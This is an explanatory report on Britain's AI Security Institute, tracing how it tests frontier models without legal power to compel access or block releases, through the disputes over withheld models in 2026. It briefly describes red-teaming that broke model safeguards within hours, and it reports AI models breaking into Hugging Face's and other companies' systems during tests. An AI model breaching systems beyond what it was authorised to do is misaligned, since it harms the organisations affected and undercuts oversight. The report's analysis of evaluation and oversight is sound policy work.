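# Government AI testing bodies and the power to regulate: what evaluation achieves without legal authority

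## What a testing body can do and what a regulator can do

Government AI testing bodies are public organisations that evaluate advanced AI models and report what they find. Britain announced the first one in 2023, and other governments followed. Most of these bodies cannot demand a model from the company that built it or stop the company from releasing it. Such powers belong to a regulator, a public body that can set or apply legally binding requirements and act against those who breach them. Several governments set up a testing body while they were still deciding whether to legislate, and politicians, companies and the public have sometimes treated testing as regulation.

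Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for AI, was asked twice in 2026 who can stop a dangerous model. On 25 February he gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which British regulators could block the deployment of an AI system once significant risks had been identified. According to the uncorrected transcript, Narayan named one law, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which sets conditions for automated decision-making. He said that in most other areas regulators check compliance after release. Chakrabarti observed that Britain had no system of prior approval like the one for medicines. Narayan replied by pointing to the AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing body inside his department, which assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks.

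On 8 July, Narayan appeared before the Business and Trade Committee for *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, suggested to him that Britain could not stop models from being released. "We cannot stop those models," Narayan replied, adding that Britain could not stop very capable Chinese models either.

Chakrabarti had asked what anyone could do about a model, but the February reply about AISI concerned what the government can learn about one. Suppose AISI found that a model gave novices real help with a biological weapon, four days before the developer planned to release it. AISI could warn the developer, ministers and the security agencies, but it could not order the developer to wait. If the developer disagreed with the finding, the release would go ahead unless another public body happened to have a power that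 applied.

### Technical capacity and legal authority

Technical capacity is the staff, tools, computing power and knowledge a body needs to find out what a model can do. Legal authority is the power under law to demand something of a developer and to impose consequences if it refuses. AISI has considerable technical capacity but no legal authority over developers.

A government can also have the power to regulate but lack the technical knowledge to use it. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked at the US AI Safety Institute from April 2024 to January 2025, gave an example in his 2025 talk *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*. He said a government could easily pass a law requiring digital watermarks, but nobody could enforce it without a technical standard, which lawmakers lack the expertise to write. Convergence Analysis, a research group, similarly argued in 2024 that a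 legislature cannot sensibly require companies to pass safety tests until reliable tests exist.

In July, Narayan defended the British arrangement on the basis of technical capacity. He told the Business and Trade Committee that Britain had pre-release access to closed models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI because of "state capacity", and that to his knowledge no country outside the United States had such access through statute. He did not rule out a statutory footing, but asked why Britain should replace a mechanism that was working. This argument has some force on how to obtain models, but it leaves open what should happen when a test goes badly.

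### What a pre-deployment evaluation involves

A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, described four techniques that it used. Automated assessments ask a model large sets of questions and score the answers. On one set of 101 microbiology questions, the models AISI examined improved from about 5% accuracy in 2021 to 60% in 2023. In red-teaming, experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and try to break its safeguards. In an early exercise with the company Faculty AI, basic prompts broke the safeguards immediately, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. Human uplift studies compare what people can do with the model's help to what they can do with existing tools such as a search engine. Agent evaluations test systems that plan, use tools and act with some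 independence. AISI applied these methods to chemical and biological misuse, cyber-attacks, effects on society, autonomous behaviour and the strength of safeguards.

The developer decides what the testers can see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view and lets testers retrain the model. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access. Even then, a developer can supply a version that does not refuse requests, which shows what the model could do if somebody defeated its safeguards. Testers without early access have only the commercial product. Its safeguards may hide the model's abilities, and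 its usage limits may prevent enough runs for a sound result.

The time allowed for testing varies just as much. Charnock and colleagues described periods from less than a week to more than 20 business days. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with more time can design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and run them again. They are more likely to miss a dangerous ability in a short period, so finding none in four days is weak evidence that the model has none.

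AISI gives feedback to the developer and, by Narayan's account, shares its understanding of the risks with national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. The AI Safety Institute said in 2024 that it would publish only selected results, and that it kept the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation. Some findings also appear in the safety documents that developers publish with their models. AISI does not declare any system safe or take responsibility for the decision to release one.

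### Non-statutory bodies and their spread

A non-statutory body is one that a government creates without an Act of the legislature defining its duties or powers. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers can therefore rename, redirect or close it without a vote in Parliament, and it can hold a developer only to what the developer has agreed to. The American institute began in a similar position. Congress never authorised or funded it, Reich said, so the Commerce Department paid for a small team out of what he called "couch change". A statute alone would not fix the lack of powers, since a legislature can create a body that has a duty to report but no right to compel anyone.

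AI safety institutes spread quickly after Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain presented its institute there, and Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American one. Japan followed in early 2024, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, while Singapore and the European Union gave similar work to bodies with other names. Governments launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in Seoul in May 2024, and its representatives first met in San Francisco that November. Reich counts ten founding members, including Canada, France and Kenya but not China. India, Brazil, Germany and Israel were part of a second wave. By then the political mood had begun to change. Safety was a side event at the Paris summit in February 2025, and that month Britain replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name.

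### Six separate powers

A legislature could grant a testing institute at least six powers, and it could grant some without the others. People often speak of giving an institute "teeth" or "statutory powers" as if this were a single step.

| Power | What it lets a public body do | What a body without it must rely on |
|---|---|---|
| To obtain a model | Require a developer to open a model for testing, whether or not the developer agrees | Voluntary access on the developer's terms or, failing that, tests of the version already on sale |
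| To obtain documents | Require training records, internal test results and reports of incidents | What the developer chooses to disclose, published safety documents, whistleblowers |
| To publish findings | Make results public without the developer's consent | The developer's agreement, the developer's own summary, private briefings to ministers |
| To set conditions | Require a change, such as a stronger safeguard, before or after release | Advice, and the developer's own wish to fix faults or keep its public promises |
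| To block release | Delay, restrict, withdraw or forbid a model | Persuasion, publicity, or another public body that holds a relevant power |
| To penalise | Impose fines or other sanctions for a breach | Damage to the developer's reputation, lost customers, private lawsuits |

A public body can usually publish its opinion without a special law, but the terms of access to a model may limit what a testing body can publish. A developer may share a model only in return for confidentiality, and it may withhold the next one from a tester that publishes against its wishes.

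AISI relied on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. In May 2024, British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concern at suggestions that it had been unable to obtain some models for pre-deployment tests, according to a committee announcement carried by Wired-Gov. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused. Naming a company puts pressure on it only if refusal damages its standing with customers or governments. A developer's home government can also affect access. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with AISI before release, then reversed the request, according to an October Telegraph report that The Straits Times carried as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

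The committee that questioned Narayan in July, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, drew similar distinctions in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) says that under a voluntary system nobody can be sure that developers will share new models before release, report incidents, or act when a public body disagrees with them about a model's safety. Better testing alone cannot solve the last problem. A body with full rights to models and documents, but none of the powers lower in the table, would know a great deal and still depend on the developer to act.

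A legal power to block AI models may do little for Britain, with or without a testing institute, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. A British order could keep a product off the British market, but it could hardly prevent a release abroad or recall a model whose files anyone can download. Narayan made roughly this argument in July, when he said that the country had to prepare for the risks as well as try to contain them.

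### Three ways of mistaking testing for regulation

The plainest mistake is for someone in a position to know, such as a minister, an official or a company that has dealt with a testing body, to credit the body with a legal power it does not hold. Showing that this has happened requires the statement itself and the law or founding document in force on the same date. AISI's official descriptions give little support to a claim that it holds such powers. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers told Parliament that the institute "is not a regulator".

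Substitution, in which someone asks about regulation and gets an answer about testing, is harder to detect because every statement in the answer can be true. Narayan's exchange with Chakrabarti is only a mild example, because he had already said that most regulators act after release and he never claimed that AISI could block anything. Showing substitution requires a record of both the question and the answer, and the evidence is stronger if the speaker never concedes that the testing body lacks the power to regulate. Kore and Dhawan report a more serious charge from some critics, that governments use institutes to delay or replace stricter rules, while supporters see institutes as a technical complement to regulation. This charge is harder to prove, because it requires documents or statements in which a government cites its institute as a reason for postponing a law. A bill that stalled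 while an institute grew would not be enough, because bills stall for many reasons.

Inferred oversight arises when the public, or a company's customers, learn that an official institute tests AI models and conclude that somebody is in charge, even if nobody in government has said anything misleading. Reich often worried about this at the American institute. He said companies had good reason to take part, since they could claim that they were not grading their own homework and might gain some protection from liability after a disaster. The institute could then come to look like a safety certification agency, which its staff were "always at pains" to deny. Evidence of this mistake has to come from the people who make it, through surveys or through what they say and write. The headline of SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* is a small example,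 since "subject to" suggests an obligation and the companies had agreed to the reviews voluntarily. In July, Maynard described AISI as "responsible for our safety", a responsibility that no law gives it. A company's true statement that a government institute tested its model would be sufficient evidence only if readers took it to mean official approval.

### The opposite mistake

A body without formal powers can still have influence. Maynard overlooked this in the same question when he said that AISI had no statutory authority to obtain models before release and was "therefore" not testing any. Narayan replied that AISI had evaluated all the core frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) in the recent releases of the three companies he had named. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-deployment evaluations with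 identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, but stresses that AISI relies on developers' goodwill.

The best evidence of a testing body's influence would be a change to a model, safeguard or release plan that followed from a test, together with some reason to think the developer would not have made the change anyway. Attention from experts is weaker evidence. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Security experts widely cited the findings AISI released six days later. By then Anthropic had already decided to keep the model from the public, because it feared Mythos could find and exploit flaws in computer networks around the world.

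## Britain, 2023 to mid-2026: a testing institute while a promised law was delayed

AISI had early access to Mythos but no say over its release because the British government chose in 2023 to build an organisation that could study the most advanced models before writing any law about them. Labour won the July 2024 election promising such a law, but two years later it had not introduced one. When MPs asked about regulation in the meantime, ministers often answered by describing AISI.

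### The taskforce, the speech and the founding paper

Before 2023, British policy was to let existing regulators deal with the uses of AI and to leave its development alone. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 raised doubts about whether that was enough. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, and his technology secretary announced a taskforce with an initial £100 million. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce. It did safety research, looked for new uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. From the start, its access to models depended on a pledge that the leading companies had made to Sunak to give it priority.

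Sunak set out the reasoning at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley Park summit. He said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, and that they should not be "marking their own homework" (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*). He added that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. "The UK's answer is not to rush to regulate," he said, citing a presumption in favour of innovation and the difficulty of writing sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". The government was instead building its own capability to evaluate models, he said, and he announced the AI Safety Institute.

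Some critics accuse governments of using institutes to delay or replace stricter rules. Sunak's "instead" is about the strongest documentary evidence for this in the British case, because he presented testing as what Britain would do in place of early regulation. But he did so openly, and he was putting testing first more than permanently refusing to regulate. In February 2024 his government said that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once understanding of the risks had matured.

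The founding paper, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented to Parliament in November 2023, described the institute more modestly than Sunak had. It said the institute was not a regulator and would "not determine government regulation". Under the paper's definition, an evaluation would not be a pass/fail test or set conditions for deployment. The paper also warned that evaluations might not find the limits of a model's abilities or show that safeguards worked.

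Sunak had told the public that his steps should give them "peace of mind", and that he wanted an international approach to "ensure AI systems are safe before they are released". The paper, however, said that the institute would not designate any system as safe. His comparison with marking homework also implies a power the institute lacks, because a teacher can fail the pupil. He was still using it in May 2026, when he told The Star that marking the companies' work was "the job of democratic institutions". The AI Security Institute describes its own purpose more narrowly, saying that it informs governments "so they can keep the public safe".

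In the founding paper, the government promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 funding as an annual amount for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show it still needed the money. The paper gave no figure for the annual amount and no target for staff numbers. The taskforce's researchers became the institute's first team, and the taskforce's chair, Ian Hogarth, stayed on to chair the institute. The institute also received priority access to the AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power that was to include the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol.

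The AI Security Institute built up its technical capacity quickly. By its 2024 progress report, it had publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, which several other national institutes now use. It was also opening an office in San Francisco to recruit there and work more closely with the American institute. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has attracted leading technical staff although it pays less than private companies.

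### The law that Labour promised

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech on 17 July, which set out the new government's programme, was more cautious. It said the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on those developing the most powerful models. None of the bills listed alongside the speech was devoted to AI.

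In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year. He said the bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. Kyle thought the voluntary system was working but still wanted to put it into law. Narayan later asked what a statute would add, given the system's success.

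The bill was then delayed several times. In February 2025 The Guardian, citing Labour sources, reported that ministers had held it back because they wanted to align with the Trump administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year to prepare a more comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright. By August the government was still preparing to consult, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025). The think tank, the Ada Lovelace Institute, is an independent research body that studies data and AI. It proposed five tests for the bill, including who would decide what "safe AI" means, how the government could know that a system was safe to deploy, and what powers regulators would have to intervene. The institute estimated that draft legislation could appear in April or May 2026 if a consultation opened in late October,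 according to MLex's *UK businesses could see an AI bill by April 2026*.

On 20 May 2026 Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, was still asking in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Narayan answered that the government had a clear strategy in the AI opportunities action plan and had delivered 75% of it, but he did not mention a bill (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026).

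The reported causes of these delays were American policy and a dispute over copyright. Neither has much to do with testing, so the delays do not show that AISI displaced the law. AISI may still have made the delay easier to defend, because ministers could describe something Britain was already doing about frontier models. The parliamentary answers give some evidence of that.

In February 2025 Kyle announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute, a change that gave it no new legal authority. His department said that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 founding paper had listed biased outputs among the institute's evaluation priorities and had included both safety and security in its scope, so the change removed bias more than it added security, although the OECD's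 entry describes it as a broader mandate. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the new name reflected AI's growing importance for national security and had probably helped to attract particular kinds of talent. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director, Adam Beaumont (2025), described a mission that had "sharpened and accelerated".

### Disputes over access in 2024 and 2025

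The companies' 2023 pledge of priority access did not specify when a company had to hand over a model, for how long, or what would follow if the testers found something wrong. The Verge Today's *Uk ai regulation draft safety* reported in 2024 that some technology companies had asked for more clarity on the timelines and on what would happen if the institute found a model risky. The article also noted that Britain had no policy to prevent the release of untested models.

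Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI and Meta had not given the institute access to their next models before release, and that Anthropic had released its latest models in March without such a test. Only Google DeepMind, based in London, had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that his company was working with the institute on how to do it. Clark was describing a practical obstacle more than a refusal. A developer may still be changing the model and its safeguards in the last weeks before launch, so an outside tester can easily end up testing a slightly different version from the one customers receive. A month after the Politico report, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee voiced concern about the institute's lack of access.

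Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish detailed information on its safety tests for more than a month. In August, 60 MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking commitments it had made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, including one to be open about how governments and other outsiders take part in safety testing. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments, and that AISI and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. In its reply, Google did not say whether AISI had received the model before the public did, which matters because a test after release can still lead to repairs but cannot inform the decision to release.

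Access had apparently improved by the end of that year. In January 2026 the government received a written question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had provided their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind was assumed to have done with Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models being tested. In July he gave the Business and Trade Committee the names of three companies whose recent core models AISI had evaluated, but neither xAI nor Meta was among them. Secrecy may help AISI to keep the companies' trust, but it also weakens embarrassment as the main sanction available under a voluntary system, because MPs cannot shame a developer for refusing if they do not know that it has refused.

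### Questions about regulation, answers about testing

The clearest case of substitution dates from October 2025, when an MP asked the department to assess how *mandating* pre-deployment tests of advanced AI and superintelligence would affect the risk to the public. Narayan (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI evaluated models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers", had tested more than 30, and had found a clear upward trend in their capabilities. Narayan described only existing testing, and neither assessed a mandate nor said whether the department had done so. The answer did not overstate AISI's powers, since it described the collaboration as voluntary.

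In April 2026 an MP asked about the merits of *requiring* independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) replied that the law should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, then described AISI's work with companies to assess safeguards and suggest mitigations. This is a milder case because the reply does state a principle, from which an MP could infer opposition to the proposal. But regulation at the point of use cannot act before a system exists, which is when the MP had asked about requiring assessments.

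Some answers that mention AISI are relevant to the question asked. When an MP asked whether the risk modelling for frontier AI was adequate, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, began with AISI's role in deepening the government's understanding of those risks. This was relevant because the question was about knowledge, which AISI exists to supply.

The Commons exchange of 20 May 2026 is harder to classify. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked whether relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient, and what the government would do to introduce enforceable standards. Narayan listed existing regulation at the point of use, new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content, and AISI's international standing. The first two are legal powers, so he answered part of the question. He ended by saying that there were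 "some voluntary requirements on top of that". Of all these statements, this one comes closest to attributing to AISI an authority it does not have, because a developer that can decline is under no requirement. But the remark was off the cuff, and seven weeks later he told MPs plainly that Britain could not stop a model.

Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, objected in the same debate that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Her question treats the images as a failure of AISI's testing, although xAI was not among the companies Narayan named in July and AISI could not have blocked Grok's release. Dodds knew the system was voluntary, so this is only a partial example of inferred oversight, but it shows how readily people hold a testing body responsible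 for harms it had no means to prevent. A clearer example is the argument that Britain needs no controls on models because AISI already provides that layer of protection. Ritchie replied in an August 2026 commentary, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, that this argument "misreads what AISI is for".

### The government's case for testing without a law

The government's first argument is that it has to understand AI before it can legislate. The founding paper said that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better than they did, and that private companies were running most evaluations of the most advanced systems, with results that outsiders could not verify. A legislature writing rules then would have had to copy the companies' definitions of danger or invent its own. Later events lend the argument some support. A law drafted in 2023 might well have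 required tests of a chatbot's answers, while the worrying incidents of summer 2026 involved agents that used tools and reached real computer systems. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) pointed out that any legal requirement would have to specify whether it covered only the underlying model or also an agent with credentials, network access and permission to run commands.

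Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute disputed the premise on the day of Sunak's speech. In Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called the claim that we do not understand AI "overly bleak", since researchers had done a great deal of work to explain how it operates and to map its social and ethical risks. This is a good reply for harms such as discrimination, which had a large literature by then. It is less convincing for AI help with biological weapons or loss of human control, where governments in 2023 had few measurements of their own. The government's argument has been weakened more by the passage of time than by Mittelstadt's criticism. By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, and Narayan's answers did not specify how much more the government needed to know before it could legislate. Without such a threshold, the argument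 can justify waiting indefinitely. It also applies less to a duty to hand over models for testing, which requires no settled view of which results are dangerous.

A second argument is that cooperation yields more than compulsion would. This was why Narayan, appearing before the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026, was reluctant to replace a mechanism that was working. He pointed out that the three developers share their models although none of them is incorporated in Britain or trains its models there. CEPA, an American think tank, attributed the institute's standing partly to its hiring of staff from Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories, which helped it win the companies' trust. AISI can also give companies information they lack about national security threats. Narayan did not go this far, but a company that wants help may show testers more than it would under a legal duty,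 when it might hand over only what the law specifies.

Charlie Maynard replied with two examples. He said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and that a shortened testing period had left it with only interim results for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan disputed that AISI had failed to evaluate the models and offered the committee further detail. Both could be right, since AISI can carry out a substantial evaluation and still run out of time before the developer settles the final version. In Maynard's examples, the companies cooperated voluntarily, but AISI still did not have enough time for a complete test.

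The American government could also interfere with the arrangement. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, said in July that the United States had delayed Britain's access to particular advanced models in recent weeks, and Narayan himself called the ability to obtain models "very tenuous". That week, researchers told MPs that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced systems, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). In September the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI temporarily. This is a serious weakness in a system built on goodwill. Compulsion would not necessarily do better, because although a British statute could penalise a company that sells in Britain, it could not overrule an instruction from Washington.

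Ministers' third argument is that existing regulators already cover the uses of AI. Data protection law, equality law and the Online Safety Act apply whether or not a company uses AI, and Narayan told the human rights committee that liability does not depend on the statistical method used. On Grok, Narayan could say that some of the images were already illegal. Britain has also filled particular gaps by making clear that developers can be criminally liable for models able to create child sexual abuse material, and by taking the new powers over chatbots. AISI talks to Ofcom, the online safety regulator, so some of its knowledge reaches an organisation that can act on it. The advantage of this approach is that it targets identifiable harms and leaves alone the many harmless uses of a general technology.

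However, the images existed before anyone could enforce that law, and there is little evidence for the claim that regulators cover the whole field. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP who attended the February session, reminded Narayan that a Commons committee had asked in 2023 for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. Narayan said he had "not seen a single look" of that kind across the whole field. His department had examined online safety and found one gap, but he could not say whether regulators outside its remit had done the same. In September the committee's report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that no single body co-ordinates the regulators, and that developers can pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. Regulators that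 oversee how AI is used also have little power over dangers in the model itself. For example, if someone commits a crime by building a weapon with a model's help, no company's compliance department will see it.

### A proposed regulator and Narayan's answer in August 2026

In a July 2026 report, the Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that AISI had built world-class technical capacity but relied on voluntary cooperation and was "disconnected from regulatory action", according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). This left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. The institute proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to open models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when harms were identified.

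A power to compel access would end AISI's reliance on voluntary cooperation, but it would not give a regulator the power to act on AISI's findings. AISI talks to Ofcom, but Ofcom's powers concern online content and would not let it hold back a model because of what AISI had learned about cyber-attacks. The Ada Lovelace Institute's praise for AISI strengthens the institute's case for legal authority, because Britain already has the technical capacity to go with it. But the leading developers are abroad, so conditions on release in Britain would matter to a company only in proportion to the value of the British market.

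The government's position changed slightly during the year. In February Narayan told the human rights committee that he had seen "no reason to suggest" that AISI's institutional design needed reform, though he would keep the question under review. By July he was not ruling out a statutory footing for AISI. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that some Claude models had entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. By then Andy Burnham had become prime minister and brought Narayan into the cabinet.

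Soon afterwards, Narayan defended voluntary testing in an interview with Paul Sandle of Reuters, reported on 3 August. He said that AISI had access before deployment to almost every frontier model from Western companies, and that he cared about outcomes more than about "obsessing only with the mechanism". If circumstances changed and regulation seemed likely to help protect the public, he said, "of course, we will look at it". He named no event or finding that would count as such a change. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that two months later the government was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

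## Britain, autumn 2026: withheld models and proposals for legal powers

Kanishka Narayan told Reuters that AISI had access to almost every Western frontier model before deployment. Five weeks later, Anthropic released one that AISI had not tested. The resulting dispute lasted about a month and did not change the law. That autumn, ministers added a clause on AI to a cyber security bill, and two parliamentary committees asked for much more.

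### The withheld models

The model was Claude Mythos 5.1, a later version of the one AISI had tested in April. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) and *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had left AISI out for the first time. Anthropic's announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The company added that it was coordinating with the American government to expand access to more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible.

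*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) recounts that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Andy Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations in New York the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and was part of a wider American framework for voluntary tests. A senior official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

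Narayan had told MPs in July that AISI had evaluated the core models in three companies' recent releases. If the policy was as old as the American official suggested, AISI must still have been getting access to earlier models, after the American agencies. Liam Byrne complained at the same hearing that the United States had recently delayed Britain's access to some models, which fits this account. A rule that American agencies go first does little harm if the developer waits for both governments before releasing a model, but Anthropic did not wait with Mythos 5.1.

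Henry de Zoete, by then AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model, Stan reported. This was more open than the British government had been in January, when it declined to say which models AISI was testing. But publicity put little pressure on Anthropic, because the company was apparently doing what its own government wanted.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. The next day, in a speech at Imperial College London and a written statement to Parliament, Narayan confirmed that tests were under way. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. It lasted at least 32 days if counted from the first reports about Mythos 5.1.

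In the statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He credited this to several weeks of work with the companies and the American government, from a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the UN General Assembly. He said the purpose was to "retain access" for AISI, but did not mention that it had lost any.

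Narayan's one example, Gemini, is a Google model, and Politico's report had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The example therefore does not show whether those two companies had resumed sharing their models. It is better evidence that they had if the American restriction covered models like Gemini and all testing bodies outside the United States, as Muncaster (2026) described it in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

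British diplomacy may have caused the reversal, but American policy was also changing. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters, in the report carried by The Straits Times, saw the reversal on AISI as a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work.

### What a power to compel access would have changed

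The White House had made a request, and no one reported a legal order behind it. A company that shares its models with Britain voluntarily can easily withhold them when its own government asks. If British law had already required developers to give AISI two weeks with every new frontier model before release, and fined those that refused, the company could have told Washington that it had no choice. The White House would then have had to drop the matter or issue an order.

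The American government might well have issued such an order. Earlier in 2026 it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to the Bloomberg report that Stan cites. Anthropic could not have obeyed both an order like that and a British duty to hand over the model. Because its headquarters, staff and most of its computing power are under American jurisdiction, it would almost certainly have obeyed the American order and dealt with the British penalty later.

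The penalty would work mainly through the British market. An AISI test could become a condition of selling a model in Britain, much as importers must meet British safety standards. Mythos 5.1 was not for sale in Britain, so a duty that applied only to models on the British market would not have covered it. Parliament could extend the duty to every model from any company active in Britain, but to enforce it, ministers would have to threaten Anthropic's existing British business over a product that nobody in Britain could buy.

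The models of 22 September are a better case for the power. If OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to sell them in Britain, a legal duty would have forced the companies to delay the British launch or persuade the White House to give AISI access. Either would have been better for AISI, though a delay would have made British customers wait. How hard the companies would have pressed the White House depends on how much British sales are worth to them, and Britain alone could put less pressure on them than a larger market could.

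A delayed British launch would also have done little for national security, because an attacker abroad can use a model against a British hospital whether or not the hospital can buy it. Britain therefore needs to know about a model early even when it cannot control the release, so losing AISI's access for a month mattered in itself. A statute would have strengthened Britain's position against a reluctant company, but in September the obstacle was another government, and Britain had to negotiate with it regardless. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI could no longer take its privileged access for granted.

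### The AI clause in the cyber security bill

In the written statement of 12 October, Narayan also said that the government was considering how to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords. The bill updates cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage IT systems for others. Organisations under the rules would have to give initial notice of a serious incident within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. Some incidents would have to be reported even if they had not yet disrupted a service.

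The government had previously resisted singling out AI in this bill. In February, when the Commons committee debated incident reporting, the government replied that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that the government was mitigating AI risks mainly at the point of use but also through its own capability, "not least in the AI Security Institute". The member who had proposed the amendment then withdrew it (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). Although the government did not claim that AISI could require anyone to report an incident, it used the institute's existence as part of its case for leaving AI out of a law. That argument comes closer to the critics' charge that institutes replace rules than most of Narayan's answers to written questions do.

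In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services that the bill covers, according to a list of amendments published by UK Parliament. This was a probing amendment, which members use to make ministers explain what a bill means. The two peers wanted to know whether the definition already included large language models and AI agents.

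The government tabled its own amendment on 19 October, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The official aim was to learn how cyber security incidents involving AI occur and prevent them from recurring. Narayan had given examples a week earlier, including reporting near misses and properly reviewing serious AI incidents. The government would then consult industry and introduce secondary legislation, which ministers make under an Act and Parliament can usually accept or reject but not amend. The same package restricted information sharing abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

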